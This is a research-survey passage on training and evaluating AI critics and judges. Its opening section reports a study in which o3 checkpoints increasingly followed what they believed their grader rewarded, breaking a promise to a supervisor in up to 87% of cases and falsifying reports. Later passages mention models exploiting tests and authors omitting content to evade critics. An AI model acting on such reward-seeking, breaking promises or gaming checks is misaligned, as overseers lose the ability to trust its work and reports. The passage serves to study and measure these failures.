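The human simulator was a thought experiment, so it doesn't show whether real models do what their grader rewards when that differs from what people want. Their ordinary behaviour doesn't show this either, because a good grader rewards what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

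They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another. For the second copy, they swapped the preferences. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The measure is

gap = rate(grader prefers the style, users don't) − rate(users prefer the style, grader doesn't)

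where each rate is how often the model uses the style. If a copy uses double quotation marks 80% of the time when the grader likes them and 30% of the time when only users do, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The researchers needed the conflict because a helpful model that learns only about the grader's taste might reasonably assume that users share it. They ran the same test with the company's leadership in place of the users, and with a fictional European law as a control.

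The method was first checked on models trained to please either the grader, the users or the leadership. In most cases it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The unmodified model already leaned that way.

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. The gaps between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to whatever the documents described.

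A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, gives the share of cases in which it broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
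|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the documents, the leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of them, so reading that the grader wanted the task done changed little. Reading that the grader wanted honesty made the model honest, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task done. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

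This evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the growth was smaller and uncertain. The models also didn't always recall the documents while working, and the method needed a lot of adjustment to work reliably. However, Højmark and colleagues cite supporting evidence from a newer model. Anthropic found that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

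None of these models was a critic, and their graders were automatic, but the results make it harder to assume that a model trained for a high score will learn only the task the score is meant to measure. A critic that had learned to pursue the score itself would report or omit the fee in the annex depending on whether it believed its grader rewards such reports or finds them annoying. A developer could run the same test on critics, using documents where graders and users disagree about whether a certain kind of flaw is worth reporting. If the critic followed the graders on that flaw, its good results elsewhere would be less reassuring.

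### Mistakes that models have in common

When a model criticises its own answer, it can miss an error because it believes the same thing it did when writing. Using a different model as the critic should help, but perhaps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

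| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. If that trend has continued, a developer can't rely on a competitor's more accurate model to make different mistakes.

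Kim and colleagues also measured how this affects evaluation by using one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were mistaken.

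An invented example shows how shared errors reduce detection. A judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a base model gets 60 of those 80 right. Both are wrong on the 20 questions the judge misses. The judge accepts any answer that matches its own. If their wrong answers match at the chance rate of one in three, the judge accepts about 7 of the base model's 40 errors and detects 83% of them. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, it accepts 12 and detects 70%. If the judge is the same model as the base model and always gives the same answers, it detects none.

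Researchers often call it self-preference when a model rates its own answers too highly. The example shows that this can happen even if the model doesn't favour its own style or recognise its own work, because it can make the same mistake when judging as it did when answering. Hiding who wrote the answer might reduce favouritism, but it wouldn't correct that mistake.

Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language-model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. That sounds low, but they estimate that the ten judges together provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for n equally correlated judges gives the same figure:

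effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With 100 such judges, the effective number of independent judges would be 4.6, and adding more could never raise it above 4.8. In up to 28% of the comparisons, treating the judges as independent made one system look significantly better than another when the evidence didn't support that.

Ordinary language models also seem to share errors with other kinds of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares them with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative for judging work against a rubric. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than their accuracy against human labels would explain, and switching to each company's more expensive models didn't change this. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. But the human raters sometimes disagreed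 with each other, and the rubrics may have relied on unwritten conventions, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that differ from the label.

The consequences are worse when a model keeps revising its work to raise its own ratings. In 2024, Pan and colleagues found that repeated self-refinement could raise a model's ratings of its own writing without raising human ratings. This is over-optimisation without any training, because each revision moves the text towards whatever the model overrates. A different judge would be a better check on the result only to the extent that it overrates different things.

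### The case for a shared model

Despite these problems, there is a good reason to let a model criticise itself. OpenAI trained its 2022 critic jointly with the base model so that the critic would have access to whatever the base model had learned. Barak and colleagues argue more specifically that a model that writes its confession straight after its answer can draw on the internal activity that produced the answer, including considerations it never wrote down. A separate critic sees only the text. If the model guessed the notice period because it couldn't find one in the lease, the tenant and a separate critic both see a confident "two months", but the model may have some trace of having guessed.

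Such knowledge seems useful when the model has deliberately done something wrong. Barak and colleagues used tests that the model's confession training hadn't covered. They found that training made the model much more likely to admit bad behaviour that had occurred and to count it as a failure. When no bad behaviour had occurred, the confessions were mostly right even before training.

But they also found that the model more often failed to confess when it had been genuinely confused. We would expect a model checking its own work to miss this kind of error. Suppose the model read clause 14 and wrongly concluded that the fee applies only to businesses. It has no record of having guessed, and when it checks its answer it will probably misread the clause again. Access to its own reasoning might even make the mistake look better supported. The results of Wen, Lou and colleagues on critiques of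 critiques fit this explanation, because Qwen almost never found the right answer when both answers it was given were wrong.

The advantage of shared knowledge is still mostly theoretical. Barak and colleagues hadn't yet tested whether a model's confessions about its own answers are more accurate than its confessions about another model's. OpenAI's code reviewer had mixed results on code from the same model, so those results don't settle the question either.

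Whether a developer should have a model critique itself or use a different model probably depends on which errors matter most. A model is well placed to report its own shortcuts and guesses, while a different model is more likely to notice mistakes the first doesn't recognize. Using both makes sense, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears if their errors are correlated. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge-model pair's error rate against known correct answers, and Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes the judges share.

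Such a set would be most informative if it separated the mistakes the base model makes every time from those it makes only occasionally. The developer could identify them by having the base model answer each question several times. A critic built from the same model may catch the occasional mistakes just by answering the question again. Its detection rate on the consistent mistakes would be a much better measure of whether it can find errors it is likely to make itself.

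## Critics rewarded by repaired answers or outside checks

A critic that learns from human judgements can also learn the judges' mistakes. The main alternative is to have a model revise its answer using the critique, then reward the critic if the new answer passes an independent check. In the lease example, the critic would earn a reward if the revised answer included the fee, even if no labeller had noticed it was missing.

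In *RL4F*, an early version of this approach, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a small critic to help GPT-3, a fixed model more than 200 times its size. For summaries and everyday plans, they rewarded the critic based on how closely the wording of GPT-3's revised text matched a reference text. This check is crude because a good summary in different words scores badly. Code allows a better check because a developer can run the revised program.

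### CTRL: testing the revised program

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic with a method called CTRL. A base model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder that stays fixed throughout, writes a program for a contest problem. The critic, which starts as a copy of the same model, writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. The base model then revises its program, and the critic's reward is 1 if the new program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

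Few of the untrained critic's critiques led to a working program, so reinforcement learning alone would have had little to reward. The team therefore began with a stage of imitation:

1. They ran each program and turned the result into a hint. If the program failed only some tests, the hint gave a failing input, the expected output and the actual output. If it failed all of them, the hint recommended starting afresh.
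2. The model wrote a critique with the hint in front of it. The team discarded critiques that mentioned the hint.
3. They fine-tuned the critic to write the remaining critiques without the hint.

In the second stage, the critic wrote eight critiques of the same program, and each led to its own revision. The training signal for a critique is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight revisions pass, their critiques get about +1.7 each and the other six get about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every critique gets zero, so the critic learns only from programs where the wording of the critique affected whether the revision passed.

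The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard contest problems, after one revision. The last two columns are percentages of all the problems.

| Critic | Programs that pass | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| CTRL, first stage only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
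| CTRL, both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

Only 7.88% of the programs were correct to begin with. The first-stage critic broke more than a third of these, and the finished critic broke about a tenth. Nearly two thirds of the improvement from the second stage came from breaking fewer correct programs, and the rest came from repairing more incorrect ones.

Spoiling right answers matters even more when a model revises repeatedly. If each round repairs a share a of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, accuracy settles at a / (a + b). Repairing 30% and spoiling 10% leads to 75% accuracy, while repairing 15% and spoiling 30% leads to 33%. With the CTRL critic, five rounds raised the pass rate to 16.24%. Five rounds with the critic also raised the pass rate of GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one it had trained with, from 20.61% to 25.45%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more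 recent problems, the CTRL critic helped GPT-4o less than the untrained critic did. One round took GPT-4o from 32.32% to 33.39% with the CTRL critic and to 35.36% with the untrained one.

The reward depends on the revised program, so a partly false critique can still earn it. One published critique concerns a program that counts the stretches of a binary string with at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counted each kind correctly and added the totals, so it double-counted any stretch that met both conditions. The critic mentioned this overlap, but it also wrongly complained that the program failed to consider every stretch, and it recommended replacing a fast method with a slow one that checks each stretch in turn. If the slow program passed, training would reinforce the false complaint along with the true one. DeepSeekMath-V2's grader is meant to prevent this by checking whether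 reported faults exist. Slow programs may be a wider side effect, because 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL on LiveCodeBench ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

Tests can also miss errors in the program. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training process for a coding model in which another model checks each submission that passes the tests for signs that it exploited them. Any submission it classifies as a successful exploit receives no reward.

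### Useful advice and correct verdicts

CTRL's second stage improved the critic's verdicts only slightly. The F1 score for telling passing programs from failing ones, averaged over the two groups, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the first stage, when the hints contained the test results, and then to 69.1 in the second.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (*Critique-RL*, 2026) found that this is a general weakness of rewarding repairs. They trained critics of grade-school mathematics on three such rewards. The first was 1 if the revised answer was right. The second was the change in correctness from the original answer to the revision. The third was 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one and 0 if the revision was wrong. With each reward, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind. The first two made it too cautious, and it left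 many errors alone. With the third, it repaired more errors but also repeatedly led the base model to abandon right answers.

The 1,000 invented lease answers, of which 300 are flawed, show how this can happen. Suppose the chatbot revises an answer only when a critic finds fault with it, and these revisions repair 30% of the flawed answers and spoil 15% of the sound ones.

| Critic | First reward | Third reward | Correct verdicts |
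|---|---|---|---|
| Never finds fault | 700 | 140 | 70% |
| Always finds fault | 685 | 209 | 30% |
| Detects perfectly | 790 | 230 | 100% |

Perfect detection earns the most under all three rewards, but it is hard to learn. A critic that can't yet tell the answers apart does better under the first reward by never criticising, and under the third by always criticising. The second reward subtracts the same 700 from every critic's total, so it favours the same behaviour as the first.

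The remedy is to train the verdict separately. In the first stage of Critique-RL, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns

(1 if the revised answer is right) + β × (1 if the verdict was right)

minus a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage critic, where β is a weight. The verdict reward has the same form as the verdict-only training that taught other critics to give wrong reasons, but the label is now ground truth, and in the second stage the critique also has to work.

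Here are the results with 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of mathematics problems. Each cell gives the accuracy of the revised answers, then the accuracy of the critic's verdicts.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Imitation only | 51.8%, 67.6% | 78.8%, 79.4% | 59.5%, 68.7% |
| CTRL | 53.9%, 71.4% | 81.4%, 83.4% | 65.0%, 71.7% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4%, 85.2% | 87.7%, 90.4% | 65.8%, 78.1% |

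To check whether better verdicts explained the whole gain, Xi and colleagues ran a test that isolated the advice. An answer checker decided which answers needed revising, and the critic only had to say how. On MATH, accuracy rose to 57.6% with the CTRL critic and 63.1% with the Critique-RL critic. If the critics differed only in their verdicts, the gap between them should have vanished, but it grew from 4.5 points to 5.5. Learning to recognise errors evidently improved the advice too.

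The advice also seems mostly sound. GPT-4o was given the correct solutions and 600 critiques that had led to a successful repair, and it rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality. About one in fifteen therefore worked without being good critiques, and the sample did not include critiques that failed.

Critics' verdicts are much less accurate on unfamiliar and difficult problems. On TheoremQA, which includes university-level science and finance, a 72-billion-parameter base model got 21.4% of the answers right. A small CTRL critic judged the answers correctly 21.1% of the time, about what it would get by approving everything. Critique-RL raised this to 46.6%, but a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored 78.6%.

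Other researchers have used similar remedies. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both the verdict and the repair, and its critics became better at locating the mistake in a solution without labels for individual steps. *ReCrit* (2026) gives the largest reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one and the largest penalty for the reverse. It gives a small penalty when an answer stays wrong, because the model may be unable to solve the problem and a large penalty could teach it to change answers blindly.

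### RLAC: checking one claim at a time

A reader can look up any single claim in a biography, but no test suite can grade the whole text. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such single-claim checks to train an author (the base model) and a critic against each other. The critic names one claim in the text that is likely to be false, and an external tool, the validator, checks it.

The reasoning starts from the goal that every claim in the text should be true. Write R(a, c) = 1 if claim c in text a is true and 0 if it is false. The text is fully correct only if the lowest of these values is 1, so the author should maximise

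min over c of R(a, c)

Finding the minimum by checking everything takes many checks, since an eight-sentence biography contains about 30 facts. But a critic that always names a false claim when there is one finds the minimum with a single check. Training therefore pushes the critic to minimize R and the author to maximize it.

In one published example, the author writes about the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud. The sixth sentence states that Wadud was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer "in a major American mosque". The trained critic flags the mosque claim, explaining that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York. The validator then confirms that the sixth sentence contains the claim and compares the claim with Wikipedia. The table shows the rewards for this critique and two others.

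| Claim the critic names | In the text? | True? | Critic earns | Author earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadud led the prayer in a major American mosque | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Wadud is a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Something the biography never mentions | No | Not checked | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows what the critic picked before training. The first validation step prevents the critic from earning rewards by attributing invented errors to the author. But the validator doesn't check the critic's explanation, so the critic would have earned the same reward if its explanation had wrongly placed the prayer in a school gym.

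The writing model produces ten biographies of each person and learns to prefer those that passed the check to those that didn't. The critic proposes several claims about each biography and learns from them in the same way. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. The validator was part of FactScore, which also produced these percentages, so any errors in the validator would affect both the training and the results.

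Two variations on a 4-billion-parameter model show that the method depends on both the validator's decisions and training the critic. When the team replaced the validator's decisions with random ones, the biographies became slightly less accurate than before training. When they froze the critic, 82.5% of the facts were correct, slightly more than the 81.7% with normal training, but the author achieved this by writing less. Its biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct facts, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with a trained critic.

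An author can always give this kind of critic less to criticize by leaving things out. If a chatbot tells the tenant about the notice period but omits the fee, the critic has no false statement about the fee to point out. The biographies had a fixed length of four or eight sentences, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

For code, the critic proposes an input on which the program should fail, which can expose omissions. One program was supposed to resize a drawing but returned a blank canvas of the new size. The untrained critic tried an empty drawing, which could not reveal the bug, while the trained critic tried a filled drawing, whose contents disappeared. The validator needs a reference program to supply the correct output. Wu and colleagues had another model write the reference programs and kept those that passed the existing tests.

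### Weak critics that only suggest a direction

All of these critics have to find something specific. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires much less of its critic, a weak model that reads a stronger model's answer and suggests a direction for revising it, for example that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs checking. The critic doesn't have to solve the problem or judge whether the answer is right.

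In one test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that solved 24 of 60 competition problems criticised the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model that solved 43. After revising its answers, the stronger model solved 45. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, a different strong model improved from 61.6% to 72.1% with critiques from a weaker model.

The team didn't test revision without a critique, so much of that larger gain may have come from having a second attempt. They did test bad critiques. Where possible, they took a critique that had led the strong model to change a right answer to a wrong one and reused it on all 16 attempts at the same question. The table shows the share of questions the model got right at least once.

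| Critique used | IFEval | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| One that had spoiled a right answer | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| One that had repaired a wrong answer | 90.9% | 92.4% |

On IFEval, most of the improvement remained even when the critiques were bad, but on science questions, bad critiques eliminated the gain.

Jin and colleagues train only on critiques that pass two checks. The strong model's revised answer must be correct, and the critique must be relevant and useful as guidance. They include the second check because a strong model may fix its answer for reasons unrelated to the critique. The filter doesn't require the original answer to have been wrong, so a sensible-sounding remark about a right answer can pass.

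The team then trains the strong model to answer without the critic. For each remaining case, they train the model to give each next word the same probability without the critique as it does with the critique. Accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and stayed close to that. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds but fell to 39.3% after ten, so a developer would need labelled questions to know when to stop training.

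The method uses a weak supervisor, but the filter requires the right answer, which isn't available when a model works on problems its supervisors can't solve.

### What replaces the human labels

CriticGPT needed people to rate critiques, whereas the methods in this table need people or other models to prepare something that can be used to decide each case automatically.

| Method | What someone must supply | What can still earn a reward |
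|---|---|---|
| RL4F | Reference texts | Advice that copies the reference's wording |
| CTRL | Tests for each problem | A false complaint that leads to a passing program |
| Critique-RL | An answer key | A right verdict with a poor explanation |
| RLAC | An encyclopedia, or reference programs | A true objection with a false explanation |
| Weak critics | An answer key and a standard for relevance | A vague remark about an answer that was already right |

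These rewards can credit a critic for finding problems a labeller would have missed, which human agreement can't do by itself. For example, a test can expose a bug that every reviewer overlooked. But a check can also miss the same kinds of problems every time, much like a judge with systematic errors. If no test covers empty inputs, more training against those tests won't teach the critic to look for bugs in how the code handles them.

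Where there is no test or answer key, researchers have mostly used another model's judgement instead. Xi and colleagues applied Critique-RL to news summaries, using a reward model to score them. The critic had to predict that score, and its average error fell from 2.77 points to 0.98. The reward model also gave the revised summaries higher scores. Both results measure agreement with the reward model, so they don't show whether the critic detects more real flaws. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a version of RLAC for questions about video clips in which the author, critic and validator all start as the same model. The validator could easily share the author's misunderstandings.

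On open-ended tasks, even a better revision is weak evidence that the critique was good. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that a model judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, yet the revisions were hardly any better on average. Giving the same critiques to a larger reviser did improve the revisions. They therefore base the reward on a model judge's assessment of whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether that weakness improved. This assigns credit more carefully, but it still relies on the judge's opinion of which weaknesses are real.

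Another substitute is a collection of good examples. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge on real abstracts of medical research grants alongside a model that tries to fool it. After training, the model fooled human evaluators 55% of the time, up from 44%. But an abstract can pass for a real one without describing research that would work.

People still have to decide what the check should cover. For the lease, software could confirm that clause 14 contains a fee, but a person has to decide whether a tenant who asks about leaving early needs to hear about it. When experts have little time, they may do more good by examining the checks than by labelling more answers, because a faulty test affects every answer to the same problem, while a wrong label affects only one training example.
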